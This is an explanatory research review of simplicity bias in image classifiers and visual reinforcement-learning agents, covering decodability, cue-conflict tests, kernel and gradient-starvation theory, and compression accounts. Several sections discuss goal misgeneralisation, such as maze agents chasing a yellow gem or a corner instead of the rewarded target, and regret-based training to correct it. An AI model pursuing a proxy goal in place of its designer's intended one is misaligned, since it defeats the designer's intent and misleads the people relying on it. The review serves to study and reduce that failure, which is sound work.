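# Simplicity bias in visual agents: when a policy uses the easiest feature instead of the most predictive one

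## The claim and the terms it needs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions and rely on easily extracted features. A visual agent is a program that chooses its actions based on images. An agent with this bias would rely on the feature that is easiest to detect, such as an object's colour, even when another feature, such as its shape, better predicts the right action. Researchers have studied the bias mostly in image classifiers, and less often in game-playing agents and robots.

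In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent could follow either the colour or the shape of its original target, but not both, and it usually went to the gem.

The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Here the agent earned reward only for reaching the line. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), who reproduced the experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the observation as an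 image of 64 by 64 pixels and the useful actions as steps in four directions. An encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into a list of numbers on which the policy acts. Image encoders are often convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the picture and so build in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, called the locality prior.

In training, the rules "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earn exactly the same reward, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Which rule the agent learns therefore depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. If the designer wanted lines, the gem-seeking agent is also a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in conditions it did not meet in training.

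It is tempting to conclude that colour won because colour is easier. That may be right, but the experiment alone does not establish it.

### Features, and what "easy" means

In this report, a feature is a property of the image that a network could use, such as an object's colour, shape or position. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) instead uses "feature" only for what a network has learned, and calls the object's own properties "cues".

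A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label or action in training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines this exactly for two-class problems. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the feature's value is z, predictivity is the probability that y = sign(z), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some papers use "discriminative" instead of "predictive".

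Availability is how easily a learner can extract and use a feature, regardless of how predictive the feature is. Its formula is not as clean as the one for predictiveness. Hermann and colleagues manipulate availability by amplifying a feature, which means multiplying its contribution to the input. In a picture, this can mean drawing the object larger. They also "nest" features by passing their values through layers of a random nonlinear network, so the learner has to undo that transformation.

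Decodability is how accurately a simple readout, usually a linear one, can recover a feature from a network's activations. To measure it, researchers freeze the network, train a single linear layer to predict the feature from the activations, and score that layer on new images. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) applied this method to untrained image networks with random weights. In one of them, colour was already perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer, while shape was less decodable and texture least. Decodability before training is therefore one candidate measure of availability, whereas measuring it after training shows what information is still present.

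A network uses, or relies on, a feature to the extent that its behaviour changes when someone alters that feature and holds the rest fixed. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure reliance by shuffling one feature's values across examples, so that the feature no longer carries any information about the label. A two-class model was depending on the feature if its accuracy drops to 0.5, and ignoring it if neither its accuracy nor its raw scores change.

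A feature can have some of these properties without the others. One of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments used strings of 32 bits instead of images. The first half carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract. The second half carried a hard one based on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1, so neither bit alone gives any hint of the answer. The hard feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, so it was highly predictive despite being hard to extract. When the easy feature matched the label only by chance, the network relied on the hard one. The easy feature was then unused but still decodable, since a linear readout could recover it fairly accurately.

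Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) trained to count objects. In the final layers, a linear readout recovered the count from the object patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the readout did poorly, but the same swap flipped the answer. The count matters to a network that counts, so this result is more about where a network uses information than whether it does. The practical lesson, also drawn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), is that the way to show information matters is to remove or change it and see whether the behaviour changes.

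### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim is that when two features are equally predictive, training tends to produce a network that relies on the more available one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines simplicity bias this way, for the case where several cues would each allow 100 per cent accuracy and the model ends up using the easiest. Hermann and colleagues observed it with both features at a predictivity of 0.9, and *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports a consistent order of preference across three different architectures. Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments are often read the same way. When both features in a pair predicted the label perfectly, colour was easier to decode from the trained network than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. Strictly, though, this result is about what the networks represented.

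The strong claim is that ease can outweigh predictiveness, so that a network relies on the easier feature even though the harder one would get more of the training examples right. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with the task of telling white swans from bears. A network can separate them very easily by colour, except for polar bears. Shape is harder to use but could be nearly perfect. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with bit strings, the network already favoured the easy feature when it matched the label 80 per cent of the time and the hard feature matched it 90 per cent of the time. Shah and colleagues built a more extreme case, in which one linear feature allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy and dozens of more complex features each allowed 100 per cent. The networks relied only on the linear feature.

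A learner that always maximised training accuracy, and chose the easiest solution only from among the perfect ones, would satisfy the weak claim and refute the strong one. Its bias would do no harm until conditions changed. Under the strong claim, the bias causes errors or lost reward during training that a better choice of feature would have avoided.

Two imperfect features together can predict better than either alone, so even the statistically best classifier may use the less predictive one. Some reliance on that feature is therefore not evidence for the strong claim. To account for this, Hermann and colleagues define "shortcut bias" as the model's reliance on the easier feature minus an optimal classifier's reliance on it, given the same data. A positive value means that the model relies on the easier feature more than is optimal. This is a weaker finding than a preference for the less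 predictive feature, which they also observed when the difference in availability was large enough.

The strong claim may also hold at one amount of data and fail at another. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the first term dominates and the cheap rule wins. A harder, more accurate rule takes over once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. To take invented numbers, a shape rule that costs 1,000 bits more than a colour rule and saves a tenth of a bit per example pays for itself after 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues found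 that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits switched features along the path this predicts. On this account, "ease outweighs predictiveness" is incomplete without a statement of how much data the learner had.

### Perfect in training, useless afterwards

In a third situation, which can be mistaken for the strong claim, several rules fit the training data equally well and the network learns one of them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images made the same way, but no better than chance when the experimenters controlled for position, because it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked, as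 would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar data could have told these rules apart.

Location is a shortcut here, an easy feature that works in training and fails when conditions change. Location and shape were both perfect predictors during training, and location became the worse one only in the final test, so the case supports the weak claim at most. The same is true of the yellow gem and of another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which learned to run to the right-hand end of each level because the coin it was meant to collect had always been there.

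If a policy uses the easier feature only when both features are equally predictive, a modest number of training examples in which the features disagree should be enough to correct it, because they make the intended feature strictly more predictive. If the policy can use the easier feature even when it is less predictive, the designer might need many such examples before they have any effect.

### Simple functions and simple features

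"Simplicity bias" also covers two ideas of what is simple. One concerns the whole function from input to output. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so even random weights tend to give a simple function. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes the bias as a preference that exists even before training.

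This kind of simplicity can be measured without naming any feature. In *SimBa*, a reinforcement learning study, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) run a grid of inputs through an untrained network, break the output into frequencies, and compute the average frequency weighted by strength. Outputs that vary slowly across the grid count as simple. Architectures that scored as simpler also earned more reward in the study's simulated movement tasks, so the researchers treat simplicity bias as something to design for.

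The other idea concerns a single feature. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. One piece is enough when a single point separates the positive examples from the negative ones, while five alternating bands of positives and negatives require four. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, instead call a network biased towards simplicity when its output depends on only a few directions in the input space. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several more definitions, including low frequency, the number of parameters a model needs, and decodability before training. He finds no consensus, although he expects the measures to agree closely outside specially constructed examples.

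In Shah and colleagues' data, the simple feature is the one that a simple function can exploit, but the two do not always go together. A policy that used only colour could still be a complicated function of it, if its action flipped repeatedly as the shade changed. A frequency score computed from random weights, before there is any task, also does not show whether the trained agent will go to the gem or the line. Evidence that networks tend towards simple functions is therefore only indirect evidence about which feature an agent will use.

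### The cue-conflict test

If two features have always agreed, an experimenter can find out which one governs behaviour by making them disagree. Geirhos and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2018 by giving photographs of one object the surface texture of another. Their best-known image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a standard network labelled it an elephant. The experiment with the gem and the red line is the same kind of test for an agent.

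As a control, the experimenters used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. If a network could not recognise the cat, an answer of "elephant" would not be evidence of a preference. They then calculated a shape bias, which is the number of answers matching the shape divided by the number matching either shape or texture. A value well above or below one half shows which feature tends to prevail on those images.

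The ratio doesn't show how much the networks use either feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model which recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20. This is a concern with the original images, because when Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks answer with any of their usual categories, the answers matched the shape 4 per cent of the time and the texture 21 per cent. The repainting also mixes the cues unevenly. In one picture, the elephant texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable.

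In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that a network may choose a feature in a forced-choice test because it is more conspicuous in the test image, rather than because the network depends on it in ordinary images. They instead suppress one feature at a time and measure how much accuracy the network keeps. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. However, shuffled images are unlike anything in training, which may account for some of the loss. Geirhos and colleagues had turned to conflict images partly because silhouettes and edge drawings raised the same problem.

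A conflict test also covers only the features the experimenter thought of. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, networks trained on photographs of faces tended to follow ethnicity over gender and age, but none of the three could account for their perfect training accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used some unlabelled feature. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the apparent preference for "colour" in the maze to whichever of the image's red, green and blue channels an agent had learned to use for detecting the line, and this could change with the random seed. Accidents on the way to an object also affect the score. In their simplified maze, the agent stepped on the other object by accident about a fifth of the time, so an agent that always aimed for the same object would score about 80 per cent, not 100.

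A conflict test alone also cannot separate the weak claim from the strong one, because that requires knowing how predictive each feature was in training, and nobody knows this for ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem by composing the training set themselves. They trained networks to classify birds, held the bird's predictivity at 0.99, and varied how often the background matched the label. They compared accuracy on pictures where bird and background agreed with accuracy on pictures where they conflicted. As the background became more predictive, the gap widened far more than it would have for an optimal classifier trained on the same statistics.

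## Theory of why trained networks favour easily extracted features

Even a model with two weights favours the easier feature. Suppose each input is (4a, b), where the features a and b are each +1 or −1, and both always equal the label y in training. The features are equally predictive, but the first is four times as large in the input, which Hermann and colleagues call amplification. The model's output is w₁ · 4a + w₂ · b, and its sign is the predicted label.

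Gradient descent starts here from weights of zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. In a linear model, each training example moves the weights in the direction of its input multiplied by its label. That product is (4, 1) for every example, because a and b both equal y, so the weights stay proportional to (4, 1). If they equal c times (4, 1), with c positive, the output is c(16a + b), and a supplies 16/17 of it on training data. If a test sets a to +1 and b to −1, the output is 15c, so the model's prediction matches a.

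The 4 counts twice, because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. Any weights with 4w₁ + w₂ above zero would have classified the training data perfectly, including some that give feature a no weight, so the reliance on a comes from the training algorithm. *The Rich and the Simple*, by Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, cites two earlier results about linear models whose classes can be separated by a straight boundary. Gradient descent converges towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is the (4, 1) direction. Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, converges towards the solution whose largest weight is smallest. Here that would make the two weights equal and cut the first feature's share to 4/5, so the model would still follow a when the features conflict.

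### When the features sometimes disagree

The example depends heavily on the two features being perfectly redundant. Suppose instead that a matches the label 80 per cent of the time and b 90 per cent, with independent errors. The best linear fit under squared error is now unique, at about 0.28a + 0.67b, so the prediction follows b whenever the two features disagree. Multiplying a by 4 doesn't change this function, because the model can divide a's weight by 4.

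The multiplication changes the route training takes to the solution. The first step from zero moves the output in the direction 9.6a + 0.8b, which strongly favours a, and the slowest part of the solution takes about 21 times as long to learn as the fastest. A linear model trained on these data would rely on the easy feature early on but lose that preference with enough training. This fits the synthetic-data experiments of Hermann and colleagues, in which linear models were nearly unbiased, unlike networks with a nonlinear hidden layer.

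They also offer a mathematical account of the difference for very wide networks. The individual weights in such a network barely move during training, and a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes how the network learns. The kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output at input x. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another, each at a speed set by a number called its eigenvalue.

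In their analysis, the two classes are clusters of points centred at (A₁μ₁, A₂μ₂) and (−A₁μ₁, −A₂μ₂). The scaling factors A₁ and A₂ represent the availabilities of the two features, and μ₁ and μ₂ increase with the features' predictivities. They rescale one feature slightly and calculate how much the shape of the learned function changes. They define a model as unbiased if it is always equally sensitive to both features.

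A linear network passes this test even when its weights are (4, 1), as in the example. The theorem assumes tight clusters, which makes the linear network's output proportional to A₁μ₁x₁ + A₂μ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the scaled inputs. With equally predictive features and availabilities of 4 and 1, this gives the same (4, 1) weights. Rescaling a feature in the theorem's sense only multiplies the whole function by a constant without changing its shape, so the measured sensitivity to each feature is zero. The theorem is therefore weaker support for the idea that linear models are unbiased than the least-squares argument or the experiments.

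The other half of the result concerns ReLU networks, whose hidden units pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. With a ReLU layer, the (approximated) kernel has two relevant eigenfunctions instead of one. Rescaling a feature changes the mix of the two, and so the shape of the output. The network turns out to be more sensitive to the first feature when

A₁²μ₁² > A₂²μ₂².

The formula implies the weak claim, because the more available of two equally predictive features always wins. It also implies the strong claim, that a less predictive feature can win if it is sufficiently more available. For example, predictivities of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to values of μ of about 1.28 and 0.84, so the less predictive feature wins once it is a little more than 1.5 times as available as the other.

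This gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The two sensitivities are equal for the first eight derivatives and differ only at the ninth, so the asymmetry could be tiny for small changes. The derivation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and covers only two-layer networks.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of tight clusters and reach a less comfortable conclusion about linear networks. In their data, most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut matches the label, and a few belong to clusters in which it doesn't. For clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, a linear network trained to convergence with squared error gives the direction of each cluster a weight of size

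w = πm / (V + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and V = 0.1. A cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.82, and a cluster with 5 per cent gets 0.33. If V were zero, both would get a weight of 1. So with realistic scatter in the data, even a fully trained linear network leans towards the shortcut.

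I would not read this as ease beating predictiveness, however.

The weights are the best linear fit to those data, and the shortcut gets more weight because more examples contain it. This fit favours a common pattern, whereas the (4, 1) model favours a large signal. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the same doubt about simplicity bias in general. It reviews evidence that networks first learn the differences between class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. It suggests that the underlying bias might just be towards frequent patterns, if simple patterns happen to be frequent in nature or because of how people collect data.

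Lim and colleagues also tested a practical image network, a pretrained ResNet-18, on photographs of birds and of celebrities. They scored the availability of a set of labels by how well it aligned with the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. Labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels, even though they were less accurate. But the researchers had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so the comparison is not fully independent. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner. Enlarging the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels raised the availability of the patch-based label.

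### Gradient starvation

The kernel results explain why a network learns the easy feature sooner. Gradient starvation is a proposed reason why it may then barely learn the harder one. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of the effect in networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

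For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the output. A large positive margin means a confident correct answer. The example's gradient with respect to the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, to 0.018 when the margin reaches 4.

In the (4, 1) model, if b were the only feature, its weight would have to grow to 4 to produce a margin of 4. With a present, the model reaches the same margin with weights of about 0.94 for a and 0.24 for b, so b has about a seventeenth of the weight it would have had alone. Feature b is as informative as before, but the examples produce almost no gradient at this margin to increase its weight further.

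Pezeshki and colleagues treat each feature as a direction in the space of the network's gradients. Each feature has a strength s, and the trained network has a response z to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing s₁² reduces the final response z₂. (In the linear example, raising the 4 to 8 would cut b's weight at a margin of 4 from 0.24 to 0.06.) They prove that starvation occurs in a very wide network when two features have unequal strengths and the training examples couple them, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof assumes that the coupling is weak. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" combines predictivity and availability, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two made one feature win.

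Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment with a nonlinear network, which had 500 hidden units and was trained to separate two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes. The network then relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, a different architecture, the Adam optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

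Starvation explains the weak claim better than the strong one, because it requires the easy feature to get the examples right. If the easy feature gives a confident wrong answer, with a margin of −4, the push from that example is 0.98, nearly the maximum. These exceptions therefore keep changing the network after the push from the other examples has faded. The network can keep relying on the easy feature only if it fits the exceptions some other way, such as by memorising them one at a time. Lim and colleagues provide some evidence for this, noting that networks can reach almost zero loss on the training examples that lack the shortcut and still do badly on new examples of the same kind.

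If confident answers cause the problem, penalising confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the square of the network's output. In their theory, this removes the coupling between features. They tested it on telling coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test data. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0 per cent.

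The decoupled network had still learned colour. On blank images that contained only the misleading colour, both networks were right 9.4 per cent of the time, but the decoupled one was much less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh colour when both were present. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned the penalty using the test data, which limits what the experiment supports. Colour was also the more predictive feature in training, because 25 per cent of the labels were deliberately wrong and shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them. The ordinary network's reliance on colour was therefore a reasonable response to its data and does not show that ease outweighed predictiveness.

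The bias also arises without cross-entropy. Lim and colleagues prove that, for a linear network, a very strong spectral decoupling penalty leads to the same relative weights as squared error, and squared error still favours the shortcut in their data. Hermann and colleagues also trained the networks in their synthetic experiments on squared error. Under squared error, an example's push equals its remaining error, so it too vanishes once the easy feature has fitted the label. A related lemma in *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) shows that, as one part of a transformer memorises the training data, the bound on the gradient reaching the slower attention layer shrinks in proportion to the square root of the loss. Other things equal, a hundredfold fall in the loss makes the bound ten times smaller.

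### The optimiser changes the bias

The choice of optimiser mattered in the linear example, and it can matter more in deeper networks. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a recent optimiser that equalises the size of its updates across directions. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of the solution one by one, strongest first, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. The idealised Muon learns all the components at once and at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first and is not biased towards a simple partial solution. However, *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that this holds only when each update uses the full dataset, because the noise from small batches restores the one-by-one order.

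Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar contrast in two-layer ReLU networks. On data where the best boundary has a bend, gradient descent learned a straight boundary based on one coordinate, while Adam learned a bent one that used both. Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with misleading features. But Adam does not reliably remove the bias, even though it reduces it. It did not restore the curved boundary in the starvation experiment, and the image networks that Hermann and colleagues trained with Adam relied more on a larger object than on a more predictive one.

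### The compression account

Marty and colleagues model an idealised learner instead of following individual gradients. The learner picks the rule with the smallest total in bits, L(p) + N · D(p), where L(p) is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of examples and D(p) is the number of bits the rule wastes per example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the total is 400 bits for colour and 1,050 for shape, so the learner uses colour. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 3,100 and 1,500, so it uses shape. The switch comes at N = 3,600, where the shape rule's saving of 0.25 bits per example equals the 900 extra bits needed to describe it.

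To apply this to real networks, the researchers need to measure how many bits a rule takes to describe. They shuffle every feature except one, train networks on larger and larger samples of the result, and record how much worse each network predicts new examples than the final network does. The sum of those excess losses is the description length. In practice, a "simple" feature is one that a network can learn from few examples. The theory therefore explains a little less than the term "description length" suggests, because it predicts which feature a network will choose from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature alone. This is still a prediction, since the features don't compete in the separate runs.

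The test used coloured handwritten digits, again divided into low and high. In the first version, the digit's shape predicted the label perfectly and its colour was right 75 per cent of the time. The theory predicts that networks rely on colour when the dataset is small and on shape when it is large. In the second version, Marty and colleagues flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so shape could be at most 85 per cent accurate. Colour alone was useless because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 100 patterns, which showed whether the meaning was reversed. A network that memorised all the patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. Here the theory predicts that networks rely on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the memorised patterns once there is enough data.

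The networks switched features in the predicted order in both versions. Across many settings of noise and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched to shape earlier. The main discrepancy was that the networks shifted gradually, while the idealised learner jumps from one rule to the next. A real network can rely partly on both features, which the theory doesn't allow for.

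The second version also shows that more data can make a network less robust, since the patterns would be useless in a setting with new ones. The first version supports the strong claim with a qualification. Networks relied on a 75 per cent feature even when the image contained a perfect one, but only while they had too few examples to learn the perfect one well.

The account also implies that the extreme result of Shah and colleagues, whose networks used a feature that was right 95 per cent of the time and ignored perfect ones, should disappear with enough data. A rule that is right 95 per cent of the time needs about 0.29 more bits per example than a perfect rule, so with enough examples the perfect rule gives the shorter total description, however complex it is, provided its complexity is finite. This applies to an ideal compressor, though, and gradient descent may not find that rule. The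 supporting experiments used only a small fully connected network with no locality prior, because measuring description lengths requires training so many networks.

### From labels to rewards

An agent learns from rewards instead of labels, which makes a rare disagreement between features easier to miss. Suppose two goals call for different behaviour in 1 per cent of a game's levels, and an agent loses 1 unit of reward when it pursues the wrong goal in one of those levels. Pursuing the wrong goal everywhere then lowers the expected return, the total reward an agent can expect, by only 0.01. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible return, the agent may have learned either goal.

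Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, build two theorems on this observation. The theorems involve a true goal and a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. A level is "distinguishing" if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal there and still fall short of the best true return by more than a constant C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Training is imperfect, so it finds some policy within ε of the best.

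The first theorem concerns the standard objective of maximising average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If α is no larger than ε, some policy is good enough to count as trained but pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where it falls short of the best true return by more than βC. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses no return in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its training loss is at most α. With α = 0.01 and both β and C at 0.9, a policy could lose at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.81 in deployment.

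The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they are not modelling inductive bias. Simplicity bias would be one reason for training to produce that policy rather than an equally acceptable one. The tolerance also makes the weak and strong claims harder to distinguish. Whenever α is above zero, the true goal predicts reward strictly better. But if training can't detect differences smaller than ε, a small advantage is effectively a tie, and a bias that only breaks ties could still determine the outcome.

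The second theorem changes the training objective to minimax regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best return possible there. An adversary chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent learns to minimise that worst case. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every level, while a policy that ignored the true goal would have far more in the distinguishing levels.

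To test how well the theorems hold in practice, the researchers trained agents in three grid mazes. In one, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. Agents trained on a fixed distribution pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key mazes, or about 1 per cent in the dish maze. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2 per cent was enough in their coin game.

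The thresholds vary tenfold, and the theorem doesn't explain why. The reason may be how easy the features are to extract, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure that, and the dish maze shows why guessing is risky. The researchers gave the agent the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in only one, to encourage reliance on the dish. Yet fewer corrective levels were enough in that maze than in any other.

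Regret-based training did better in most cases. One method stored high-regret levels and replayed them, and a more flexible one also made small edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based variant learned the true goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The flexible method, when given the exact best possible return, succeeded in all three mazes at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

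Without that knowledge, a method has to estimate regret from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level. In the key maze, this estimate was so poor that the flexible method did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels there had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, and the method underestimated the agent's regret. The methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, and when there were none, they could succeed only if the edits could create some.

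### What agents do differently

The kernel, starvation and compression theories all assume a fixed set of labelled examples, but an agent produces its own data, so what it has learned affects what it sees next. In the dish maze, an episode ends when the mouse reaches either the dish or the cheese. A mouse that already heads for the dish will end many of the episodes that distinguish the two before it learns that the cheese gives the reward, which reduces the evidence against its early preference.

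This also weakens the safeguard that limits gradient starvation in classifiers. When a classifier makes a confident mistake, the label supplies the right answer and the example produces a large update towards it. An agent that reaches the dish and gets no reward learns that this went worse than expected, but not what it should have done instead. Until the agent happens to reach the cheese, it may get little useful signal for learning a harder feature that would have led it there. The theorems above don't cover this case, so this is a plausible extension of them, not a proven result.

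It is also unclear what to count as N in the compression formula. The theory assumes independent examples, but successive frames from one maze are nearly identical. A million frames from a hundred mazes contain far less evidence about which goal is right than a million frames from a million mazes. If the two goals differ only in some levels, the number of distinct levels is probably closer to the right N. The kernel analyses treat the network's internal features as fixed, but an agent's encoder can change substantially while the policy also changes the images the encoder receives.

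The minimax regret theorem does allow the training levels to change, but its assumptions are also demanding. The policy must be able to see the whole level. If it can't, as with a robot that sees only what is in front of its camera, even the best policy has some regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee can become much looser. The designer must also be able to train on the distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and the reward must be correct there, even though these levels are rare and the designer may never have considered them when writing the reward.

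## Experiments on image classifiers

Classifiers are easier to test than agents because the experimenter controls the whole training set, including how often each feature matches the label. An experiment supports the strong claim only if the network relies on the easier of two features when the harder one is more predictive, and could have learned the harder one from the same number of examples. If it couldn't have, ignoring the harder feature doesn't reduce its accuracy.

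### What an untrained network already contains

Hermann and Lampinen generated 100,000 images, each showing one object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, at a random position and angle. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Before training, colour was the easiest feature to decode from both networks, followed by shape and then texture. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of another. A linear readout from AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing.

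Training a network to classify by one feature made that feature more decodable and the others less so, although they could still be decoded above chance. When two features each predicted every label, training again left one more decodable than the other, and the weaker one was sometimes less decodable than before training. For example, when colour and shape both predicted every label, shape was harder to decode from some layers of a trained AlexNet than from the same layers of an untrained one.

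Hermann and Lampinen suggest that inspecting an untrained network is a way to predict, with little compute, which features it might use once trained. The evidence is promising but limited to two pairs of features in two convolutional networks. The order of the features in each pair must also depend partly on how the images look, so a fainter colour or a coarser texture might have changed it.

They also paired a perfect feature with one that matched it in only 10 to 90 per cent of images. The perfect feature always became more decodable with training. The imperfect one mostly stayed the same or became less decodable, and became slightly more decodable only at 90 per cent. These image experiments therefore give no sign that a partly reliable feature displaces a perfect one.

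Ease did outweigh predictiveness in their experiment with bit strings, where the network favoured an easy feature that was right 80 per cent of the time over a hard one that was right 90 per cent of the time. When two yes-or-no features disagree, exactly one is right, and more often it is the more predictive one. An optimal classifier would therefore have followed the hard feature in every conflict. The network could learn the hard feature, and did so when the easy one was uninformative. This is an instance of the strong claim, but the experiment involved no images, and scarce data may explain the result, since the network had only 256 training examples.

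### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues built images by joining a handwritten digit, the easy half, to a small photograph, the hard half. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these images all reached 100 per cent accuracy.

In the randomisation test, shuffling the digit halves left the networks' scores unrelated to the correct class, while shuffling the photographs barely changed the scores. The networks had ignored the photographs, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

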